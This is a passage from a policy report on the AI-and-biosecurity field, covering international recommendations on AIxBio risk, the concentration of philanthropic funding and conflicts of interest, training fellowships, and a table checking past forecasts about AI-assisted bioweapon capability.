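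Most of the text is softer. Only one of the 20 recommendations begins with "require", and it calls for governments to "actively consider" what should happen when a test finds a dangerous ability. The passage on open models recommends that governments analyse the benefits and risks of different kinds of release. Chinese developers have built much of their reputation on open models, and American developers disagree about them, so firmer wording would probably have drawn fewer endorsements.

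The largest omission is government weapons programmes. The endorsers reaffirm the norm against biological weapons but don't say how to catch a state that breaks it. Goldsmith describes the Convention's lack of a verification procedure as a central weakness. The group could hardly have addressed the subject, because it included a Russian state university and Britain has accused Russia of violating the Convention by poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin. NTI and a Chinese arms-control association also avoided government programmes in their joint statement.

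The text also doesn't call for rich countries to pay for sequencing machines or laboratories in poorer ones, though it does call for governments to train their own experts. Nine of the 13 countries in the parent dialogue are in Europe, and none is in Africa or Latin America. CECIDE, an African organization, endorsed the text, but that doesn't show that it helped shape it.

An undated and apparently later version of INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* no longer lists St Petersburg State University as an endorser, which leaves the text with no Russian endorsers. INHR does not explain the university's absence. The new endorsers are Pour Demain, from Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, from Hong Kong. The 20 recommendations are unchanged.

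### Who sets the priorities?

Critics say that people in Washington, London and San Francisco decide what the field works on. The INHR text offers some evidence for this. It uses the Johns Hopkins center's term "capabilities of concern", and its phrase "responsible scaling programs" echoes the name of Anthropic's safety policy. Founders Pledge paid for the dialogue behind the text, and Sentinel Bio endorsed it and supports several organizations whose ideas appear in it.

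But the same text takes its definition of a general-purpose model from the EU AI Act and its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from the World Health Organization. It also cites the Tianjin guidelines as a precedent. The drafters borrowed from whoever had already written something usable, which favours rich institutions in any country, since they have the staff to write such documents.

The United States is not clearly ahead on binding rules, since the EU proposal would cover the whole market and American policy covers publicly funded research. Hopkins expects that American conditions for selling DNA could still spread screening worldwide faster than diplomacy would, because foreign companies want American customers. The suggestion to close the European market to providers that don't screen relies on the same incentive. If it works, providers in many other countries will follow the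 rules of the first large market to adopt strict ones, and a small country's best chance to influence those rules is before they are adopted.

The critics are mostly right about money and about which dangers get studied, but less right about law. The field is led by people in places with good hospitals, who naturally worry about the worst conceivable pandemic. It has produced excellent tests of whether a chatbot knows virology, but much less work on crop disease or on what a country with few laboratories should buy first.

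### Does unofficial dialogue change official policy?

There is little evidence that this advice changes what governments do. The INHR endorsers can't bind their governments, and the participants spoke only for themselves. Their clearest request is for every government to name an official contact point, which would take little effort and be easy to announce. If many governments did so, that would be a promising sign, though other groups could also claim credit.

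It is even harder to credit the INHR text with changes to the Biological Weapons Convention. The endorsers want a scientific advisory process for the treaty, but governments were already negotiating one, and Britain had submitted a paper in support. If members adopt it, the INHR text will have contributed a little to that decision.

The influence of advice is easier to trace when it goes to a single government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience ran a workshop before the British guidance and presented its cost study six months before the government said it would consider a law. This timing is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it, because the government faced similar pressure from DNA companies, AI developers and alarming news reports. Unlike the INHR group, the centre regularly takes part in officials' discussions of the decision.

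Unofficial talks may be most useful for finding out what the other side would accept. Chinese institutions have endorsed screening DNA orders and customers in two texts, the INHR recommendations and the statement with NTI. An American official can cite both when proposing screening to Beijing, which makes the proposal less risky. The unofficial texts leave out government weapons programmes, so officials have no similar endorsement to cite on that subject. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so they will need Russia's agreement to strengthen the treaty on government weapons programmes at their 2027 review conference.

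## Paying for the work: who funds the field and how concentrated the money is

Founders Pledge paid for the INHR dialogue, and Sentinel Bio helped pay for RAND Europe's study of DNA screening. Coefficient Giving funds many of the think tanks and testers in the field. An organization with one main donor can lose most of its income if that donor stops funding it, and organizations that share a donor may study the same questions and give the same answers.

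### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates possible grants and recommends them to wealthy donors. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team says in its *Request for Proposals* that it has awarded "hundreds of millions in grants to date" and expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026.

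Only part of that budget concerns AI. The team mainly wants AI evaluations convincing enough to make people act on a bad result, and safeguards that hold up as AI gets better at coding. The budget also covers work on protective masks, clean air and mirror life. Earlier biosecurity grants included $2.3 million to the drug company Exscientia and $1 million for an influenza drug.

A few recipients get most of the money. One page of Open Philanthropy's grant list shows 25 grants, mostly from 2023 to 2025, totaling $34.4 million. The five largest make up 69% of that sum. Two went to SecureBio, and one each went to the Council on Strategic Risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

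Sentinel Bio makes grants, helps start organizations such as BioTrust and advises other donors. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, it advised an outside donor to give the Johns Hopkins center $1,076,000 for general support. Sentinel Bio also argues for policies. GCBR Organization Updates reports that its staff gave expert advice at the German parliament and published a guide to DNA security with the Institute for Progress. A fund that pays for policy research while arguing for particular policies has a stake in the findings, even if it doesn't review drafts.

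The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the smaller donors, distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It gave about $1 million in 2025 to one of the two RAND centres that became CAST, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

Governments spend far more than any of these donors. By one estimate, the United States spent about $24 billion on biosecurity in 2023, but most biosecurity money goes to work that would exist without AI, such as developing vaccines and tracking disease.

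AI developers pay testers and support others through the Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund. OpenAI has also invested in Valthos and Red Queen Bio, two start-ups that work on defences against biological threats.

### What the main recipients get

In January 2017, Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant until then. It explained its reasons in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017). In September 2019, it gave the center another $20.2 million (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*).

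Open Philanthropy granted SecureBio $4 million over three years in November 2024. Its page *SecureBio — General Support* lists three related grants, which bring the total to about $9.4 million. At least $4 million of the total was for detecting pathogens rather than testing AI.

RAND has received at least five gifts, totalling $38.5 million, since Jason Matheny became its president in 2022. The largest was $14 million for biosecurity, according to Good Ventures. The other four were for technology policy more broadly, and part of the $10.5 million described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* went to a new centre for research on China.

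In the table, dashes mark figures too uncertain to give.

| Recipient | Major funder | Amount | Share of its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Open Philanthropy | $20.2 million over three years from 2019 | – |
| NTI | Sentinel Bio, for AI-biosecurity policy | – | – |
| SecureBio | Open Philanthropy | $4 million over three years from 2024 | One of several sources for its AI team |
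| RAND | Good Ventures | $14 million for biosecurity | Small for RAND, larger for CAST |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years from 2024, plus matching | At least 70% of this funding round if fully matched |
| IBBIS | Microsoft, for controlling access to data, and Sentinel Bio, for a customer-checking standard | – | – |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Open Philanthropy | $4.6 million in 2025 | – |

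Grant records rarely show how dependent a recipient is on a donor, because they list what the donor gave but not what the recipient spends. The terms for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience come closest to showing this. According to Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*, Open Philanthropy gave £4 million and offered to match up to £3 million raised elsewhere. If the centre raised nothing, Open Philanthropy would supply the whole round. If it raised £3 million, Open Philanthropy would supply £7 million of the £10 million total, or 70%. Open Philanthropy's share would fall below half only if the centre raised more than £7 million from other donors. The centre may have income outside this round, but the offer shows how a donor can encourage a think tank to find other supporters while remaining its main one.

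### Two ways to measure concentration

In the early 2020s, a researcher under contract to Open Philanthropy roughly estimated that foundations spent about $1 billion a year on biosecurity. The Wellcome Trust, a British health foundation, and the Gates Foundation each accounted for more than $300 million, largely for vaccines, treatments and tracking disease. Open Philanthropy spent about $30 million, or 3% of the total, and three donors with similar priorities brought the combined share to about 4%. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even if it were half as large, Open Philanthropy's share would be only 6%.

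Coefficient Giving's spending has grown since. If it directs $100 million in 2026 and all other foundations together still give $970 million, its share of the total will be about 9%.

By the same estimate, work on engineered pandemics and other global catastrophes alone received roughly $42 million a year, about 70% of it from Open Philanthropy. However, the researcher reached the $42 million by adding up what those four like-minded donors gave. Open Philanthropy's true share was probably lower, because the total leaves out any other funders of such work.

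Research on AI and biology is also cheap compared with vaccine development. METR estimates that the virology test, the Active Site trial and LAB-Bench cost $5.2 million together. A budget of $100 million a year could fund all three 19 times. A donor can therefore provide a small percentage of biosecurity philanthropy and still fund much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons.

The broad total is the right one for judging whether other donors could take over this funding. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's grant is about $1.7 million a year, less than 0.5% of the Wellcome Trust's estimated biosecurity spending. Large health foundations could easily afford to replace the grant, though most have chosen to fund other work.

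Only a think tank's own budget shows whether it can risk annoying its donor. The clearest case is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology policy. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money, including $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021.

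### Do shared donors produce shared conclusions?

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had largely created, and the first group cost nearly $3 million. Horizon also had a biosecurity fellow in Senator Todd Young's office, and the fellow spent more time on Young's role in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology than on AI policy.

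Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might make only one serious attempt to regulate AI and could waste it on speculative dangers. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests.

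That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write the White House's executive order on AI. It had also obtained a recording of a meeting where other employees voiced concern about RAND's AI work. Some feared that RAND was becoming a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money. Many of them worry about advanced AI.

In an interview for *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Brendan Bordelon, the reporter behind the story, described how a donor could shape conclusions without giving orders. He said Open Philanthropy often set few conditions on its funding beyond the subject, so many think tanks took up that subject, and people who doubted its importance became reluctant to say so. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes one such doubter, an AI and biosecurity researcher who wanted to stay anonymous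 "to avoid losing funding" and complained that Washington had skipped the question of whether there was a risk at all.

Much of the other coverage repeats Politico, so it adds less independent evidence than it seems to. Fortune (2023) summarised the October article, and VentureBeat repeated the finding that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Senator Ted Cruz also relied heavily on Politico in a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), but he gave the sum as $16 million.

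Politico's and Cruz's figures include different gifts. Politico's combined $5.5 million for AI work in April with $10 million for biosecurity in May, while Cruz's combined the April gift with the $10.5 million from October. The three gifts total $26 million, so both figures were too low.

Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but the company doesn't own or fund the charity. Cruz's better point was that the executive order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress. That is decent evidence that RAND influenced the government, as think tanks exist to do, but not that a donor influenced RAND.

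### How well the replies hold up

RAND told Politico that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and CSET said that it chooses its own projects and recommendations. These replies address the charge that donors change findings, but Bordelon's account doesn't depend on that charge. Donors can shape the debate without changing any findings, by choosing whom to pay. In Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny's earlier work had impressed it, and it let him decide how to spend all five gifts. This gives RAND a lot of freedom, but the donor chose someone whose judgement it already trusted. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) similarly says that donors in general often support people who already agree with them.

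The second reply is that much of this was disclosed. Politico had found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website, and Open Philanthropy publishes a list of its grants, so Fortune went too far in describing the influence as covert. But in April 2023 a RAND researcher sent several people a plan for licensing AI developers, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final. Horizon said it didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about AI, whereas Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, and that the programme valued ideological diversity.

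Grant pages also vary in how much of the donor's reasoning they include. Open Philanthropy summarised its reasoning for the 2017 Johns Hopkins grant, but its page on general support for SecureBio has only three sentences, which give the amount, $4 million, but not what the grant was meant to achieve.

Defenders also point out that few other donors pay for this work. That explains why a think tank would depend on one donor, but it does not make the think tank more independent. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, made a similar argument about fellows, saying that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts so that programmes like his would no longer be needed.

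The most convincing reply is that grantees have published results that a donor worried about AI might not have wanted. RAND received $26 million in 2023 and published its null result in January 2024. Sentinel Bio helped pay for the Active Site trial, whose main result was also null. Both studies addressed the question that the anonymous researcher said Washington had skipped.

Open Philanthropy also gave a $37,000 grant to measure how well a group of experts working together does on SecureBio's virology test, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. The best models outscore individual virologists, but a group would probably do better than those individuals, which could make AI look less impressive.

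These examples are evidence against crude censorship by the donor, but they can't show how many studies researchers never proposed because they didn't expect funding. Coefficient Giving's current request shows how this could happen. It asks for "rule-in" evaluations, tests that could establish a danger, of whether AI can help experts with new pathogens, but it doesn't say what result would convince it to spend less. However, it also asks whether particular biological datasets really limit what dangerous models can do. A negative answer would weaken the Johns Hopkins center's case for controlling data, so the donor is willing to fund work that could embarrass one of its own grantees.

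Critics also suspected a financial motive, because the licensing that the network favored might protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

Shared funding doesn't explain the agreement on DNA screening well, since DNA companies and Chinese institutions also support it. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology is a less independent example of that support because of Young's fellow. Shared funding explains much more about which dangers get studied. Without these donors, fewer people would work on engineered pandemics, and some might work on crop disease or ordinary outbreaks instead.

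### What evidence would show influence

Donors choose people who agree with them, so comparing funded and unfunded organizations can't show on its own whether money changes their positions. A better method would follow the same organizations over time. Suppose ten think tanks receive a new donor's money and ten similar ones don't. At first, three in each group favour licensing AI developers. Two years later, six of the funded ones and four of the others do. Support grew by one think tank without the money, so the money might explain two of the three changes in the funded group. With so few organizations, the difference could also be chance.

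A change in a donor's priorities provides another test of whether it influences its grantees. If they began to recommend whatever the donor had just started to favour, without new evidence, that would suggest influence, whereas continuing to recommend things it had stopped funding would suggest independence.

For a particular study, the grant agreement would show whether the donor may read drafts or veto publication, and earlier drafts would show whether anything changed after the donor read them. Researchers could also count how many funded studies were published. If a donor paid for 20 experiments and only 12 were published, readers would need to know what happened to the other eight before trusting the published results as a whole.

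### Money from AI developers

An organization that wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving may have to depend more on AI companies. SecureBio, for example, charges developers licence fees, which make it less vulnerable to Coefficient Giving's decisions but more dependent on companies whose products it judges. Pooling developers' money, as the AI Safety Fund does, makes a tester less dependent on any one company, but doesn't help if a finding would be unwelcome to the whole industry.

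OpenAI's investments in Valthos and Red Queen Bio raise a different problem, because OpenAI could profit from protecting people against a risk it helped to create. Both companies sell biological defences. They have more customers when people worry about biological attacks, and OpenAI's models are one reason for that worry.

There is a reasonable case for the investments, since OpenAI knows more than most investors about what its models can do, and defences need funding. Neither start-up decides whether an OpenAI model is safe to release, so the conflict of interest is less direct than when a developer pays its own tester. It would become more serious if OpenAI cited the start-ups' products as a reason to release a more dangerous model, or if the start-ups' staff felt unable to criticise OpenAI in public. The conflict may also last longer than one created by a grant, which ends after a few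 years, because OpenAI has a financial interest in the start-ups until it sells its shares.

Donors can own shares in developers too. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The Washington Examiner reports that he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. At $100 million a year, the stake would pay for five years of biosecurity grants. He can no longer gain personally from the shares, but his charity has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so some of the organizations that assess Anthropic's models could benefit indirectly. Selling the shares would remove this conflict. Until then, the charity could reduce it by telling grantees how much of its wealth depends on Anthropic.

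### When a main donor changes course

Coefficient Giving's 2026 request for proposals lists several established lines of work as outside its core priorities, including detecting unknown pathogens through genetic sequencing and disinfecting occupied rooms with ultraviolet light. The charity says it is "much less likely" to fund work in these areas. It had previously given SecureBio $4 million for pathogen detection in two grants, as much as it gave the organization for general support.

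Money for detection may still be available. The charity still wants to support people who persuade governments to pay for it. It also recently recommended a grant to the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity so that Blueprint could make its own grants, and Blueprint has now invited proposals on detection. But a laboratory that used to apply to a large charity would then have to persuade a politician or a smaller organization.

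If three-year grants run from the month of the award, Coefficient Giving's general support for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ends in August 2027 and its general support for SecureBio ends in November 2027. A change in the donor's priorities that year could disrupt a leading British adviser and a leading American tester within months of each other. Coefficient Giving also says it doesn't know when it will hold another open round, so newcomers that missed the May 2026 deadline must meet a higher bar.

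Coefficient Giving is finding more donors, which makes its grantees less vulnerable if Moskovitz and Tuna lose interest. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the charity directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, more than twice as much as the year before. This protects grantees less well if the biosecurity team changes its view, because the new donors rely on the charity's recommendations.

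Work can run short of money even when a large donor considers it important. Coefficient Giving lists DNA screening among its priorities, but IBBIS needs funding to keep improving its free screening tool. The amount it needs is less than half a per cent of what the charity expects to give for biosecurity this year.

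## Training and placing people: fellowships and courses

The donors who fund research on AI and biology also pay to train people for it, because many of the jobs need skills that few people combine. A virologist may never have tested a language model, and a machine-learning engineer may not know which of its answers are worrying. SecureBio's AI team wants people who work on its evaluations to know both language-model engineering and biosecurity, according to MATS's *SecureBio AI*. Even fewer people also know how governments work. BlueDot Impact's online course page, *Biosecurity*, describes people with both political skill and credible technical knowledge as "usually missing".

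Most such claims come from organizations that run the training and so have a reason to stress the shortage. Pivotal, which runs research fellowships in London, believes the gap in biodefence is so large that "even a single cohort matters a lot". Job adverts offer some independent support. In July 2026 GCBR Organization Updates listed openings at 11 organizations, about four of which wanted people to work on AI and biology together. One was Google DeepMind, which wanted someone to lead its work on how attackers might use AI for biological and other weapons. The list covers only part of the market, but it suggests that the demand is real, fairly small and partly for senior people.

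### What the programmes offer

| Programme | Place | Length | Pay | Size or selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's biosecurity course | Online | 30 hours | None, but free to take | Groups of about eight |
| SPAR | Remote | 5–20 hours a week | – | 13–20% of people who applied for up to five projects |
| ERA's AIxBio fellowship | Cambridge, England | 10 weeks | About £6,560 and housing | – |
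| Pivotal's Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | London | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000 | At least 20 people |
| MATS's biosecurity track | Mainly Berkeley and London | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month and housing | About 5% for MATS as a whole |
| Johns Hopkins' Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity | Several workshops | Part-time for a year | – | 25 of more than 270 applicants |
| Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship | Washington | 6 months | $70,000 | – |

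The selection rates for SPAR and MATS come from rounds before either had a biosecurity programme, so they are only a rough guide.

BlueDot's course is for beginners and assumes no knowledge of biology. In each session, participants spend two or three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material for two hours on a video call led by a biosecurity expert. The course is enough for them to learn the vocabulary and find out whether the subject interests them, but not enough for them to do research.

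In a research fellowship, each person works with a mentor on a project, usually to produce a paper, a policy brief or a test for AI models. Most of the programmes are very new. ERA, which already ran AI fellowships in Cambridge, held its first AIxBio round with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub from January to March 2026. It paid each fellow £5,250 for eight weeks. Based on the salary listed in EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), the summer round paid the same £656 a week for ten weeks. *AIxBio Fellowship 2027 in Cambridge* (Kamuri, 2026) announced another round for 2027.

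SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs beginners with professionals, began accepting biosecurity projects in spring 2026. It is the easiest to combine with a job and requires no research experience. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI-safety researchers, started its biosecurity track that autumn.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), in Massachusetts, is also starting an AIxBio fellowship. It advertised for a founding organizer at up to $130,000 a year in *Program Lead, AIxBio*. According to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, CBAI's existing AI-safety fellowship pays $10,000 for nine weeks, which gives some idea of what the new one might pay.

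The Johns Hopkins programme is for people who already have careers. Its fellows attend three workshops in a year and join a network of more than 330 alumni. *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) lists the employers of the 25 fellows in the 2026 class. Ten worked for governments, the European Commission or the World Health Organization, and others came from RAND, SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Fellows therefore mainly gain contacts. For example, a British official who meets a SecureBio scientist there will know whom to call when a new AI model comes out. The Council on Strategic Risks runs a shorter mid-career programme that combines an online course with two and a half days in person, according to *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*.

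A few programmes focus on government. The Horizon Institute, whose funding critics have attacked, places fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Fellows in the National Academies' *Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship* work outside the agencies but have access to mentors who are current or former agency staff. The fellows study how to regulate new biotechnology products that existing rules don't fit. Ideally, each scientist, engineer or doctor works with someone from law or policy. Pairing them is probably a faster way to address the shortage than training one person in both areas. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* introduced another group of policy fellows, whose subjects include stronger biosecurity protections.

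### From application to job

A person can apply for a research fellowship and complete it in under five months. Applications for ERA's first AIxBio fellowship closed on November 5, 2025, and ERA planned to hold interviews the next week and make final offers two weeks after that. The fellowship ran from January 26 to March 20, 2026. In the last week, fellows presented posters at a symposium with more than 90 attendees, where they could meet employers. Grace Braithwaite, who co-founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, reported a few weeks later that around half of the fellows were in biosecurity jobs.

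ERA's *Alumni outcomes* also describes the career of one fellow, Claire Dennis, who went into AI governance rather than biosecurity. She joined the fellowship in 2023 after a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton, and while there she co-wrote a report on the role the United Nations could play in governing AI. She then became a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and she now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

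The fellowship may well have been the turning point Dennis calls it, but she had already studied AI policy at Princeton and held a policy fellowship at another AI institute, so she might have found similar work without ERA. Such records also go out of date quickly, and the alumni list on the same page still gives her previous employer. The list names 27 of more than 200 fellows, whom ERA presumably chose because they had done well.

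Percentages for a whole group are better evidence than selected stories, but Braithwaite doesn't give the size of the cohort, and half of eight people would be much weaker evidence than half of 30. Some of the fellows may have worked in biosecurity before they applied. MATS reports that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. An earlier MATS announcement put the share at about 80% of all alumni. The two figures cover different groups, so the difference may not reflect a real decline. Neither includes anyone from the biosecurity track, whose first fellows finish in December 2026.

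None of these figures has a comparison group. This matters a lot when a programme is so selective, because many of the people it accepts would find a good job anyway. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and roughly 120 got offers, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*.

MATS could find out how much difference it makes without running an expensive experiment. In the last stage of selection, its mentors rank the applicants, make offers to the highest and put others on a waiting list. The people who just missed out are probably almost as able as those who just got in, so MATS could contact both groups two years later. If 75% of the fellows and 60% of the others were working in the field, MATS could attribute about 15 percentage points to the fellowship, not 75. The comparison would be imperfect, since mentors might have had good reasons for their rankings, but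 far more informative than testimonials. The Oxford Biosecurity Group has already published an evaluation of how well its 2024 research projects built up people's skills and careers.

### Who hears about them and who gets in

Braithwaite was a doctor in Britain's National Health Service and had only just heard of biosecurity when she joined a weekly working group in Cambridge. She credits the group with inspiring her to leave medicine. The group was invitation-only, so an equally able doctor who didn't know any members would not have had the same chance.

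Recruitment for the fellowships also relies on personal contacts. ERA asked readers to recommend the programme to suitable people, because it finds that people are much more likely to apply when someone recommends it to them. Pivotal offered $1,000 for each recommended candidate it accepted. Both posted these requests on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already share the movement's concern about catastrophes. The programmes can also share mentors. Gary Abel, a co-founder of the screening company Fourth Eon Bio, has mentored fellows at SPAR, MATS and ERA, according to MATS's *Fourth Eon Biosecurity*. This makes sensible use of a rare expert, but if many mentors did the same, fellows at different programmes would hear much the same opinions.

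The organizers say they welcome people from any background. MATS tells applicants that their reasoning is "more informative to us than credentials are", and ERA pays for international travel and helps with visas. BlueDot Impact, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and the research group Apart organized a hackathon for people without biosecurity experience, where a newcomer with no contacts could get noticed. BlueDot advertised a fast track to the CBAI fellowship as one of the prizes.

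These measures broaden the range of professions more than the range of opinions. Pivotal accepts economists and engineers, but it wants them to "take catastrophic biological risk seriously". That requirement is reasonable for a nine-week programme on the subject, but it makes people who think the money should go to ordinary epidemics unlikely to apply, so the graduates probably won't do much to challenge the field's priorities.

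Regional programmes could do more. *Run a local version of the Introduction to Biosecurity* offers support to people who want to adapt and teach a four-week course in their own region. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Strengthening Biological Threat Reduction Capabilities Across Africa Fellowship Announcement* describes a $900,000 grant for a three-year programme for rising African decision-makers. Its fellows are more likely to influence what African governments work on than a few people who move to Cambridge or Berkeley. The established networks still need to recruit more widely, since only one member of the 2026 Johns Hopkins class listed an employer outside Europe and North America, a medical university in Pakistan.

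### Novices with sensitive material

Some of the most useful projects for a fellow involve information that could help an attacker. Active Site told MATS applicants that it expected to have chat logs, weekly notebook entries and other data from a new 2026 trial with novices by the start of the autumn programme. A fellow could use these to check whether newer models still give the bad advice that held people back in 2025, but some of these records could be information hazards.

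MATS expects its fellows to follow rules on publication and disclosure, which they work out with their mentors early on. Fourth Eon requires fellows to sign an agreement that covers confidentiality and a review of dual-use risks before publication. These precautions are good at stopping fellows from publishing something dangerous that they believe is harmless. They are less useful against carelessness, such as leaving sensitive files on a personal laptop, which is harder to notice when people work remotely.

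Selection doesn't solve this problem either. For the summer 2026 round, MATS used a language model to screen out weak applications and to score the rest on research, technical and soft skills. None of those scores measures whether someone can keep a secret. Later interviews may help, but discretion is hard to judge in an hour.

Mentors' reviews also depend on how much time they have. One MATS mentor offers a half-hour meeting each week, which is five hours over the whole programme. Research managers can help with planning, but they may not recognise a hazardous result in virology. It would be safer for most beginners to choose a project that never involves such material. Much of Pivotal's list avoids it, including projects on protective equipment and safer buildings.

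### Projects chosen by a funder

Two of MATS's biosecurity mentors, Janika Schmitt and Toby Webster, work for the fund Sentinel Bio. Schmitt, a programme officer, explains in MATS's *Janika Schmitt* that the fund has examined more than 200 points in the biotechnology supply chain where access checks might stop an attacker, and kept six. The fund is already convinced that three of the six deserve money soon, so fellows who choose those work on how to secure them. Fellows who choose from the other three investigate whether the idea is worth pursuing. Webster's projects, described in MATS's *Sentinel Bio*, concern biological data and models, and he may design some of them to inform the fund's strategy.

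Fellows' findings will be used, which is unusual for beginners. Schmitt promises that their work will "directly shape Sentinel's grantmaking strategy". But a fellow who hopes for a grant or a job afterwards may be reluctant to tell Sentinel Bio that its plan is wrong. Schmitt's second set of projects guards against this because she counts ruling out an idea as a success, but her first set mostly assumes the answer. It would help if fellows working on the first set also had to write down what evidence would make the fund change its mind.

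Pivotal has a similar overlap, since one of its mentors works for Coefficient Giving, which recommended the grant for the fellowship. Applicants who want more freedom have other choices, such as Active Site, which lets fellows develop their own projects if these fit its research.

### More graduates than jobs?

Pivotal's first cohort alone has at least 20 people, and several programmes now run more than once a year. The July list of vacancies had openings at 11 organizations, some of them for executives or assistants. Many more jobs appear elsewhere, so these figures don't fully measure supply and demand. Competition for training places is already intense, though it varies by project. In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project had 249 applications and its least popular had five.

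A field can have too few experts and too many beginners at the same time. Someone hired to run a laboratory trial needs years of experience, which a ten-week fellowship can't provide. If the programmes produce mainly junior researchers, they could leave the hardest vacancies unfilled and disappoint many of their graduates.

The organizers mainly respond by paying people for longer. Pivotal offers up to two more months for strong projects, and ERA may fund fellows moving into especially valuable jobs. MATS offers extensions of six to 12 months, at $7,680 a month in its winter 2027 round, and says more than 80% of fellows who apply for one get it. Coefficient Giving also has a fund for individuals who want to move into biosecurity. Extensions let fellows finish papers and gain experience, but they also make placement figures harder to interpret, because a person on an extension is working in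 the field even though no employer has hired them.

Some graduates start organizations instead. MATS says 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI-safety start-ups, and it now has a separate track for founders. New organizations create jobs, but many of them would have to ask the same few donors for money.

The British government's AI Biosecurity Lab could also hire people from these programmes, since it needs staff who understand both AI and biosecurity. However, the government wants "leading industry and academic technical talent", according to its announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. That might include an experienced virologist who has spent ten weeks learning to test language models, but probably not a recent graduate who has spent ten weeks learning both subjects.

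## Checking the record: which forecasts held and which advice was adopted

Anyone deciding which of these organizations to trust can compare what they said a few years ago with what has happened since. This works only for statements with a date and an outcome that outsiders can observe. It also helps to separate forecasts about capability (what AI can do or help someone do) from forecasts about harm, because a forecaster could be right about capability and wrong about harm if a model became very dangerous but nobody used it in an attack.

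Policy advice needs a stricter test, because governments often do things that dozens of organizations have recommended, and each organization can then claim success. An adviser deserves credit only if there is some sign that the advice made a difference, such as officials changing a draft after receiving it.

### Eight statements and how they turned out

| Date | Statement | About | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
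| July 2023 | Amodei: in two to three years, AI may be able to supply the missing steps for large-scale biological attacks | Capability | Undecided |
| October 2023 | Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues: releasing the weights of future models will spread the ability to obtain pandemic pathogens | Capability | Undecided |
| 2024 | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley: making biological weapons is very complicated even with information from AI | Capability | Held for novices with mid-2025 models |
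| December 2024 | Peppin and colleagues: current AI poses no immediate biological risk | Harm | Held so far |
| Early 2025 | Surveyed experts: AI will not match a top team on the virology test before 2030 | Capability | Failed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI: its models will soon reach its High level | Capability | Held, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| By early 2026 | Parry and colleagues' forecasters: 27% of novices with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks | Capability | Failed |
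| 2026 | Hausenloy: there could be a societal-scale attack within a year | Harm | Undecided until 2027 |

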